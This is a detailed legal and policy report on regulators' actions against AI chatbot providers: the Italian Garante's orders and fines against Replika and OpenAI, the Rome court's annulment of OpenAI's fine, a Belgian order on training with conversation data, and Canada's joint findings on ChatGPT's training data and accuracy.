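The Garante checked the app before acting. According to its urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were underage. The app stores classed Replika as suitable for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service excluded only children under 13 and required parental permission for older minors.

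The Garante could not tell from Luka's privacy policy which legal basis the company relied on, but it ruled out a contract as the basis for processing children's data, because minors in Italy lack the legal capacity to conclude a contract for a service like this one. The authority was also concerned about emotionally vulnerable adults. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, and the Garante thought that a product designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to them.

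The Garante ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of all users in Italy. Since Luka did not know its users' ages, an order limited to children would have been hard to carry out. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure that requires the full board to ratify such measures within 30 days.

Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy and began to negotiate. It introduced an age gate that asked for a date of birth, and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. For Italy it proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, which would use the payment card as a further age check. On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. It examined how well Luka met them before adopting its final decision in April 2025, the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

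| Condition set in June 2023 | What the Garante found by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Show users an updated privacy policy before registration | The policy listed legal bases and said the service was for adults, but it was only in English and gave no storage periods |
| Put an age gate on every registration page | Users could later enter a date of birth that made them minors and keep their access |
| Impose a cooling-off period after a failed age check | The 24-hour wait did not work in a private browser window, where a user could register with another email address |
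| Make it easy to object, and to access, correct or delete data | No remaining defect recorded |
| Plan a process to keep out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language | The app asked users to confirm their age only if they clearly stated that they were under 18 |
| Plan a way to report inappropriate replies | Users could report replies, but the authority could not establish what happened afterwards |

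### The fine and the separate inquiry into training

The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros, according to its press release *AI* of 19 May 2025. The fine was for the state of the service on 2 February 2023. The authority also gave the company 30 days to correct the defects that remained in its privacy policy and age checks in 2025.

The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for training its language model in time, but did not rule that the company had no valid basis. The old privacy policy referred vaguely to the service, consent and other legal authorisation, and did not mention model development. Luka later submitted an impact assessment that named legitimate interest as the basis for training, but the document was undated and unsigned and did not analyse the three conditions for relying on that basis.

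Luka maintained that it used no personal data for training. It said it used users' reactions, satisfaction ratings and short snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. This claim needs testing, because a few lines about an unusual illness or a family quarrel may still identify someone. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into the model's whole life cycle and asked Luka about its training data, its risk assessments and any anonymisation.

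According to a note in the press release, an appeal against the decision is pending. No ruling is publicly known, so the fine still stands but is not final. An appeal does not by itself suspend a fine. In OpenAI's case, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) treated the ancillary penalty as automatically suspended when the company appealed, whereas suspending the fine required a court order.

The same court annulled OpenAI's fine because the company had acquired a recognised Irish establishment before the Garante decided. Luka made a similar argument in 2023, saying that employees in the Netherlands took part in its decisions about data. But it did not supply a Dutch company's name and address or any registration document, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The OpenAI judgment will probably not help Luka unless the company has given the appeal court better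 evidence.

The Replika fine and the earlier OpenAI fine, issued in November 2024, both concern the period when generative AI was launched to the public. The Garante expressly classed Replika as generative AI and assessed the service as it stood in February 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the OpenAI decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on that period. Elsewhere the article limits the claim to violations linked to ChatGPT's launch, between November 2022 and March 2023, and that narrower claim is consistent with the Replika fine.

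### Belgium's order to a chatbot app

Belgium's Autorité de protection des données addressed training on users' conversations in a decision published on 17 November 2026. According to its *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, the case began with a complaint about an app for creating personalised chatbots. The authority did not name the company.

It divided the conversations into ordinary and special category data. The company could rely on legitimate interest to train its model on the ordinary data, because training made the chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had several safeguards in place. For the special category data, it needed users' explicit consent and did not have it. The company had also not told users clearly enough how it used either kind of data, although it corrected its policy on ordinary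 data during the proceedings.

The authority issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply with the GDPR in how it uses sensitive data and what it tells users about that use. If the four months run from publication, they end in mid-March 2027. After that the company must pay 1,000 euros a day for each of the two breaches. The parties have 30 days to appeal, so they could still challenge the order in early December 2026.

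The legal distinction is clear but hard to apply to a chat. A user may mention depression or a same-sex partner in any message, and the authority counts data as sensitive if such facts can be inferred from it. The company will have to filter out these passages reliably or ask for explicit consent before it trains on any conversations. The decision also conflicts with Luka's argument in Italy that users who volunteer sensitive information thereby give explicit consent. The Garante had cited the rule on special category data in its urgent order but dropped it from the later charges, so it never ruled on that argument.

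### Protecting children and dependent users through data rules

The Garante had also suspected Luka of breaking the rules on children's consent, but in 2025 it found no breach. Luka had declared Replika an adults-only service, so it had no duty to find a legal basis for processing children's data. The authority relied instead on data minimisation and data protection by design, reasoning that a service for adults does not need children's data and that Luka had collected more than necessary by failing to keep children out. This led to a fine, but under this reasoning a child's exposure to sexual messages counts as a problem of excess data. It may also encourage companies to declare their chatbots adults-only, since they then need a credible age check but no parental consent.

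Emotionally dependent adults benefited less from the case, since they pass any age check and can agree to the terms. None of the six conditions limited how Replika builds attachment in adults, even though the original order had cited its effect on mood as a risk. When the order took effect, it also cut off every adult in Italy who relied on the chatbot for company. Robert Grosvenor of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, quoted in the Inquirer's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, said age verification might protect some of the most vulnerable but would not address other harms, such as bias and discrimination. The Belgian order comes closer to protecting people who confide in a chatbot, because it restricts what the company may do with what they share, though not how the chatbot gets them to share it.

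Still, privacy law let the Garante act quickly. It could stop the service based on press reports and its own checks, without first proving that Replika had harmed a particular child. The order also pressured Luka into offering to give up sexual conversations in Italy, which the GDPR does not require of a service for adults. A law on chatbot safety could have addressed such content directly, and would not have left adults' protection to what the company offered in negotiations.

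Age checks also conflict with data protection, the principle used to justify them, because more reliable checks require more personal data. Users can easily invent a date of birth, while a payment card or an identity document is more reliable but has to be collected from every adult. The Garante acknowledged that Europe had no common standard for effective age verification, but held that this did not excuse Luka from checking. It made similar demands of OpenAI. It did not specify how much additional data a company may collect from adults to keep children out.

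## Italy and ChatGPT: a suspension, a fine and an annulment

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, 15 million euros. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the responsible authority before the Garante reached its decision. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT.

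### The leak and the emergency order

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), faulty code had duplicated some prompts and answers and sent them to the wrong users. The fault could also reveal the names and email addresses of subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. It may have affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during those hours, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI fixed the problem the same day, reported it to the Irish DPC on 23 March and informed the subscribers on 24 March, but did not notify the Garante.

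The Garante learned of the leak from the press and opened a case on its own initiative. The case soon went well beyond the leak. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on them. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an urgent order limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, the same measure the authority had used against Replika. The full board ratified the order on 8 April.

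OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law. This stopped the company from collecting new conversations there but did not help Italians whose web pages and posts were already in the training data. OpenAI kept running the same models elsewhere, and none of the Garante's later conditions required it to delete or retrain them.

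### The nine conditions

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and two days later its managers spoke by video to the board of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again.

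| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice that explains the training to users and non-users | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let users and non-users object to training on data obtained from third parties | Offered European users an online form for objections and erasure requests, as well as an email address |
| 3. Correct false personal data in ChatGPT's answers, or erase the data if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by email or through the same form, and said it was still researching correction |
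| 4. Show people the notice before they register, and show it to existing users | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on the contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | Offered an opt-out form |
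| 7. Exclude minors with an age gate based on the age they declare | Blocked new users who gave an age under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed that a parent had consented |
| 8. Submit a plan for age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside provider in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and advertisements in newspapers without the Garante's agreement |

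Some of this was already in place before the ban. Users had been able to opt out of training by contacting OpenAI's support staff since the launch in November 2022, and through an online form since February 2023. The company already had a privacy policy, which it had updated two weeks before the ban. People who did not use ChatGPT benefited most clearly, because they had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened, as OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024.

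When someone asked for a correction, OpenAI trained the model further to fix the error if it could, and otherwise filtered the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. After an erasure request, it filtered the answers and excluded the data from the training of future models. Filtering the answers removes nothing from the existing model. OpenAI also told the Garante that personal data lose their material form once software has turned them into tokens for training. The Garante did not rule on this argument, and the Hamburg Commissioner made much the same one three months later.

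Some changes applied outside Italy. The Garante had asked OpenAI to offer the objection and correction tools "at least" to people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI made its objection form available across Europe. The training notice and the users' opt-out form were on its public website. Age verification applied only in Italy, and OpenAI prepared its impact assessment only for users there.

For that task it hired Yoti, an age verification company. After a short trial, users could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Yoti passed on only a session number and the result. The chatbot's operator can therefore check ages without receiving identity documents, which partly solves a problem the Replika case left open, although Yoti still has to process the documents. The selfie method had a stated error of 1.79 years, which matters most for users close to the age limits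 of 13 and 18.

The information campaign caused the most serious dispute. On 15 May 2023 the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI also bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa*, set up a web page and offered the Garante a video to publish through its own channels. The Garante objected strongly three days later because OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but in June the Garante judged the newspaper and television plans unlikely to reach enough people and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. The campaign's reach mattered because people who had never visited OpenAI's website were unlikely to find the new objection form unless someone told them about it.

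### What economists learned from the ban

Economists used the ban as a natural experiment because it came without warning and applied in only one European country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, collected hourly data on the coding output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days (difference-in-differences). The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

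The researchers also examined how people got around the block. They combined data from other countries into an artificial Italy that followed the real one's trend before the ban, then compared the two afterwards. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, showed a significant increase in the use of circumvention tools. One reason for the quick recovery may be that many programmers regained access. If so, the study measures the disruption from suddenly losing access and having to find a way around the block, and it provides little evidence of how much a fully effective ban would disrupt work over months.

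A later version of the work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), suggests that the 50% figure may not apply to all programmers. It uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Both versions compare whole groups of programmers, since GitHub data do not show who was using ChatGPT. They also cover only one occupation, which adopted the technology unusually early.

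In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI had share returns about 9% lower during the ban than less exposed Italian companies. This comparison cannot separate the effect of losing ChatGPT from investors' fear that Italy would regulate AI more strictly in future. The ban also lasted only four weeks, a short period in which other news could have affected the same companies.

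The studies are good evidence that suspending a popular service has immediate drawbacks and that some users will evade the block. The studies did not measure the benefit to the people whose data OpenAI was processing, so they cannot show whether the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### The European taskforce

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in spring 2023, so any national authority could act against it. The Cross-Border Data Forum lists investigations in Spain, Poland, France and several German states. The Polish case began with a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented biographical details, and the French authority received at least five complaints. On 13 April 2023 the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate this work.

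The taskforce could help authorities exchange information and agree on an approach, but it could not decide a case. Under the GDPR, a lead authority must draft any joint decision, and OpenAI had no lead authority. The taskforce's report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views. The report said that OpenAI processed the data to train a model, which does not necessarily require giving accurate information, but that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate anyway. OpenAI therefore had to explain that the answers are generated probabilistically and may be unreliable, though this warning did not release it from the GDPR's accuracy principle.

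Italy was the only country to reach a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another EU authority said on a call that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. That decision had not been published as of March 2026.

### The decision of November 2024

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, heard the company in April, adopted its decision on 2 November and announced the fine on 20 December. It assessed the service as it stood on 30 March 2023, except in the later dispute over the information campaign. It also gave the date on which it considered each infringement complete, and these dates became crucial in court.

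| Infringement | Complete, according to the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | 23 March 2023 | 320,000 euros |
| No demonstrated legal basis for training before the launch | 30 November 2022 | 9 million euros for this and the next two together |
| Inadequate information for users and non-users | 30 November 2022 | |
| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023 | 5.68 million euros |

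OpenAI said it had notified the Irish DPC of the leak because it believed the DPC would inform the other authorities. But it did not incorporate its Irish subsidiary until 24 March 2023, the day after it notified the DPC. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every authority whose residents were affected. It considered this a minor breach because the leak affected few Italians and the company had reacted quickly.

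The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI and its lawyers started work on the legitimate interest assessment on 11 January 2023 and completed a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after the launch. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for the training, and left that question to the Irish DPC. It took a similar approach to Replika's training in April 2025, five months after this decision.

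OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it at first, because it had released ChatGPT as a research preview with an English-only interface and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. In its view, the law began to apply once people in the EU discovered the service and used it. The Garante answered that the law's application depends on the provider's intention to offer a service, and that a free, easy-to-use website open to people in the EU showed this intention from the first day. The Garante's answer is more workable, because otherwise a company could not tell on what day its duties began. But it does not settle whether the GDPR applied before the launch, when OpenAI collected much of its training data but offered nothing to Europeans. The Garante avoided that question by dating the infringement from 30 November 2022.

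On transparency, the Garante found that the privacy policy was available only in English and that people could not read it before entering their details to register. OpenAI told users in the policy that it might use their data to "improve" its services, which in the Garante's view did not make clear that this included training AI models. The policy contained no information for non-users, although more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI pointed to some 170 research papers, blog posts and other items it had published since 2016, but the Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have read them. The transparency finding was probably the Garante's strongest, because people who do not know that a company holds their data cannot object.

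The Garante based its age finding on OpenAI's terms, which required parental permission for users between 13 and 18 but provided no way to check it. It dropped the charge about children's consent because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users rather than on consent.

More than a third of the fine was for the information campaign, compared with about 2% for the leak that had started the case. The Garante took the campaign seriously because it had been a condition for letting the service return. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, and again required that it approve the content. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante had never used this power before.

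OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. That implies revenue of a little over 750,000 euros, but the published decision omits the figure. The Garante used OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about 948 million euros, as the GDPR requires for calculating the maximum fine. The fine was 1.58% of that turnover, and the maximum for a single serious infringement would have been about 38 million euros.

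OpenAI's comparison is relevant to proportionality, but Italian revenue is a poor measure of the harm. OpenAI introduced subscriptions only in February 2023, so it had earned money from Italian subscribers for just two months when the ban began. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the Garante thought the training data might concern the entire Italian population. The Cross-Border Data Forum makes a better case that the fine was high by noting that it was almost as large as the 20 million euro penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

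OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. It went to court instead, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

The Tribunale di Roma ruled for OpenAI on 18 March 2026, and its reasons became public on 28 May, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). The judge, Damiana Colla, examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was that the Garante had no competence to adopt the decision.

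The judge began with the one-stop-shop rule, which covered ChatGPT because its processing affected people in several member states. OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, but the Irish DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had charged OpenAI but had not yet decided the case.

The GDPR does not expressly address what happens to an investigation when a company acquires an establishment partway through. The judge therefore relied on Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Such opinions are not legislation, but the judge treated this one as an authoritative guide to the regulation. The Board explained that if a company creates its main or only establishment during a case, it benefits from the one-stop-shop, and "any pending proceeding"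 goes to the authority of the country concerned. That authority then continues the case in cooperation with the others. A change of establishment after the final decision has no effect on competence. The Board chose this cut-off because it is objective and reduces the risk that two authorities both claim a case or that neither does.

Under the rule, the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024, but it should have transferred them to Ireland as soon as the DPC recognised the company's Irish establishment. It therefore had no power to decide the case nine months later.

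The Garante had expected this objection. Following a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, it distinguished between breaches that last over time or consist of a series of similar acts, and breaches that are already complete. It accepted that Ireland's DPC was competent for the first kind if they were still going on in February 2024, so it sent the DPC the charge about ChatGPT's false statements. It kept the breaches it considered complete, reasoning that the authority competent when they occurred should punish them.

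Its main textual support was paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions it was addressing "mainly" concern continuing infringements. The judge drew the opposite conclusion, since "mainly" does not mean "only". The problem arises most often with long-lasting infringements because they are more likely to overlap with a change of establishment. But a case about completed infringements can also still be pending when the company's establishment changes, as OpenAI's case was.

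The judge also objected on practical grounds that the Garante's distinction would make competence uncertain, because it is often unclear whether an infringement is complete or continuing. A court would have to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority should have handled it. If a company had committed several infringements, different authorities could end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

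The Garante described the missing legal basis, the poor notices and the lack of age checks as complete on 30 November 2022, the day of the launch. Yet when it assessed the gravity of the same infringements, it said that they had lasted until 30 March 2023 and ended only because of its emergency order. Both dates fall before OpenAI had a recognised Irish establishment, so the inconsistency does not defeat the argument, but it shows that the classification is less clear than a rule on competence requires.

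The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The judge replied that the GDPR had applied throughout and that only a fact had changed, OpenAI's place of establishment. None of the exceptions that let a national authority act alone applied either. The processing also affected people outside Italy, the 2024 decision was not an urgent provisional measure, and the Irish DPC had not declined to take the case. The judge noted that other national authorities investigating the same conduct had sent their files to Ireland after February 2024.

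The court therefore annulled the fine and the order for a new media campaign, and released OpenAI's guarantee. Each side had to pay its own costs because the questions were new. The court did not decide the other nine grounds, including whether the GDPR applied from the launch, whether each infringement had occurred and whether the fine was excessive. The judgment did not concern the emergency order of March 2023, so it does not affect an authority's power to suspend a service whose operator has no establishment in the EU.

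### Whether anyone can still decide the case

Christakis and Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the judgment may have left no authority with competence over OpenAI's launch. In their view, the court explained why the Garante had lost competence but not how the Irish DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time of the conduct. They add that a company under investigation in a dozen countries could escape by opening an office in a thirteenth just before the first fine. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

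In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm instead considers that the alleged infringements remain open and that the case has merely passed to the DPC. The text of Opinion 8/2019 favours this view, since transferring a pending case to an authority that could not decide it would make little sense. The Garante also cited a passage in which the EDPB said that the new lead authority may use the evidence gathered by the previous one. But the judge acknowledged that the opinion is not a primary source of EU law, so OpenAI could still challenge the DPC's competence if the DPC tried to punish it for the launch. The ChatGPT taskforce added to the doubt by saying, in a footnote to its report, that pending cases should be transferred if they concern infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature", which is closer to the Garante's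 position than to the court's.

Even if the DPC can act, the judgment gives companies from outside the EU a reason to seek recognition of an establishment as soon as an investigation begins. OpenAI said it had been preparing its Irish subsidiary before the leak, and the court made no finding about its motives. The judgment also gives authorities a reason to decide quickly when a company has no lead authority. The Garante had more than ten months between its emergency order and the DPC's recognition of the Irish subsidiary. If it had decided the case in that time, the change of establishment would not have affected its competence.

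The Garante received the judgment on 19 March 2026 and said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons. Italian procedure allows an appeal only on points of law, to the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court. No such appeal is publicly known, and the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment.

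In its November 2024 decision, the Garante referred two main questions to the Irish DPC: whether ChatGPT's false statements about people violate the accuracy principle, and whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interest for training. The DPC has had at least part of the Italian file since then. As of early December 2026, no DPC decision is publicly known on either question or on the infringements that the Rome court left undecided. Canadian regulators, by contrast, published findings on ChatGPT in May 2026.

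## Canada and ChatGPT: findings on training data and false statements

In May 2026 Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had unlawfully trained ChatGPT on scraped personal data. The Garante had left open whether this training was lawful. None of the four Canadian regulators fined OpenAI or issued a binding order, and they disagreed about whether the company's later changes had solved the problem.

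### The investigation

According to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, the federal office announced an investigation on 4 April 2023. This was five days after the Garante's emergency order. Someone had complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their data without consent. In May the office replaced that case with a broader joint investigation with the three provinces, which covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The offices published their findings on 6 May 2026, after OpenAI had retired both models, in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

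The investigators studied OpenAI's written submissions, interviewed employees in San Francisco and tested ChatGPT as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Most of what the investigators know about the training data and the later safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or employees in Canada. The offices disagreed because OpenAI had trained the models partly on Canadians' data, kept the datasets, and done the training to offer a commercial service. The Garante had left open the equivalent question under the GDPR.

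### Whether OpenAI collected too much

Under the federal law, a company may collect personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The federal office considers how sensitive the data are, whether the company has a legitimate need, and whether the collection meets that need. It then asks whether a less intrusive method would work as well at comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. The provincial tests are similar.

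All four offices accepted that developing a chatbot is an appropriate purpose. They also accepted training on users' conversations, because OpenAI used only some of them, separated them from the users' accounts and filtered out certain identifiers.

The offices objected to the scraping. The data for the first stage of training came almost entirely from public web pages and amounted to trillions of words. OpenAI had removed pornographic and pirated material and, for GPT-4, sites that compile people's personal details, but it had not excluded social media or websites for children. The offices concluded that the datasets must have included medical information, political opinions and data about children.

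OpenAI replied that a general-purpose model has to learn from informal conversation, and that no less intrusive method could produce a capable one. It cited a September 2025 Google study in which a model trained with differential privacy performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The offices pointed to a filter OpenAI later developed to mask personal details before training. In their view, it showed that a less intrusive method would have been available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with "innovation and forethought".

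This inference is weak because a tool developed years later does not show what OpenAI could have built at a comparable cost before 2023. But the offices had a simpler argument available: excluding websites for children required no new technology, and OpenAI had already excluded other categories of site.

### Whether people had consented

Canadian privacy law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest basis, so a company needs consent unless a specific exception applies. OpenAI claimed that it had implied consent. It said it could not identify and notify everyone in its datasets, had explained its practices publicly, and did not build profiles of individuals. It also cited a 2025 Alberta judgment about Clearview AI, in which the court said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

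The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices rejected the comparison with search engines. Search engines were familiar and directed people to existing pages, whereas ChatGPT was new and generated text that could be false. People who had posted on a forum years earlier could not have expected anyone to train such a system on their posts. Some of the data was about people who did not know that others had posted it. Website owners could not block OpenAI's own crawler until August 2023, after the company had collected most of the public data for both models.

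OpenAI also could not rely on the exception for "publicly available" data. Canadian regulations limit it to sources such as directories, registries and certain publications, so it does not cover everything publicly accessible online.

The three offices also found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to train on users' conversations. OpenAI showed new users a single notice that it might use their chats for training. People without an account saw the notice only after they sent their first prompt. OpenAI said that a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. The offices doubted that this number reflected what users wanted, partly because until April 2024 anyone who turned off training in the settings also lost their chat history.

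### Openness and accuracy

OpenAI described its training data as publicly available information, licensed material, and information from users and human trainers. The offices thought readers might not realise that this included old blog posts and forum comments. OpenAI objected that more detail would burden developers and do little for individuals. The federal office agreed that OpenAI did not have to name every source, but wanted a clear overview of the main categories.

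Under the federal law, personal data must be as accurate, complete and up to date as their purpose requires. OpenAI had tested its models on nine subjects, including history and mathematics. GPT-4 answered about 70 to 80% of the questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The offices inferred that 20 to 50% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. However, the tests did not measure the accuracy of statements about people, and OpenAI said they were never meant to represent overall accuracy. More damagingly, OpenAI admitted that it had not assessed the general accuracy of the two models' statements about individuals.

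In the offices' tests, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project and repeated the claim when the tester asked it to confirm. A warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, so users had no practical way to check where a claim came from.

The federal and Alberta offices found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rule. British Columbia's office found a breach only where someone used the output to make a decision about the person it described or where OpenAI disclosed it to another organisation. Quebec's office made no finding because its accuracy rule applies only when a company uses the data to make a decision about someone.

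### Individual rights and accountability

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) says that users could export their account data, but the files were hard to read and sometimes incomplete. It also says that OpenAI gave people access to their information in the training data only if it could verify that the information related uniquely to them, so someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared there.

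OpenAI handled corrections and deletions mainly through the output filtering it had described to the Garante, which used a blocklist of people's verified data. It said that removing particular information from a trained model was not feasible. The offices accepted that the technical problems were real, but held that OpenAI had to do more because it had collected so much data with so few limits.

On accountability, the offices criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT before it had measured the accuracy of personal data in the answers or completed a retention policy. OpenAI kept scraped data for "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, which set no real limit. An OpenAI co-founder had said publicly that factual accuracy was the company's biggest concern before the launch, and that it released ChatGPT after "limited evaluations".

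### Why the outcomes differ

| Authority | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Federal | Violations on all issues, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Violations, unresolved because of the consent rules |
| Quebec | Purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved; no finding on openness or accuracy |

The federal law lets the Commissioner consider the circumstances when deciding whether consent is implied. The office concluded that people now know more about AI training than they did in 2022, and that the new filter greatly reduces the risk to them. It therefore accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models. It acknowledged that the training data will still include some information about private individuals, including information that other people posted years ago.

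This reasoning is partly circular. People have come to expect AI companies to scrape the web because the companies did so, in OpenAI's case unlawfully. General awareness of AI training also does not help someone who does not know that a former colleague has written about them online.

The laws of British Columbia and Alberta leave less room for this kind of assessment. In British Columbia, consent can be implicit if the purpose is obvious and the person voluntarily gives the organisation their data for it. The organisation can instead give people an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to refuse. Alberta's rules are similar. Someone who posts a product review has not given it to OpenAI for training, and OpenAI has no practical way to notify everyone mentioned on the web. OpenAI cannot solve either problem with a better filter.

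What this means for ChatGPT today is less clear. In the joint findings, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia and its Alberta counterpart declined to rule on future models. But the Alberta office's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) says OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data. Taken literally, that would make it unlawful to train on scraped data about people in either province unless an exception applied or the legislature changed the law.

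Quebec's privacy authority, the Commission d'accès à l'information, took a third approach. It found that OpenAI had not documented whether the people in its scraped data had been properly informed or, where necessary, had consented. The Commission did not rule out lawful scraping, but recommended that OpenAI check its sources and avoid collecting data when in doubt. OpenAI also invoked an exemption for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The Commission thought this might cover some licensed news, but not the web in general.

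Quebec was more lenient about chats in one respect, since it considered the notice to account holders sufficient. But since 22 September 2023 its law has required services with privacy settings to apply the most protective setting by default, and ChatGPT trained on users' chats unless they opted out. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only disclosure to others, not internal use. The Commission replied that the rule also covers collection and use, and that a trained model might disclose parts of a chat to other users anyway. On this interpretation, any consumer chatbot in Quebec that trains on chats by default breaks the law, even if it clearly notifies users.

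In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Scassa sees the different outcomes as a strain on joint investigations. The federal government officially treats the provincial laws as substantially similar to its own, but OpenAI now faces different conclusions about the same training data.

### What each office can do next

The federal Commissioner cannot fine OpenAI or issue a binding order. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) promised to keep monitoring the company and called for a more modern privacy law. The federal government has since given notice of a bill to update the private-sector law, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*.

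The three provincial offices could have issued binding orders but made only recommendations. Quebec expressly left open further investigation or orders. An order about training data would probably end up in court. OpenAI is already contesting a more limited order from British Columbia's privacy office, which demanded documents for a separate investigation related to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. In October 2026 the office said that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the demand (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

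### OpenAI's safeguards and commitments

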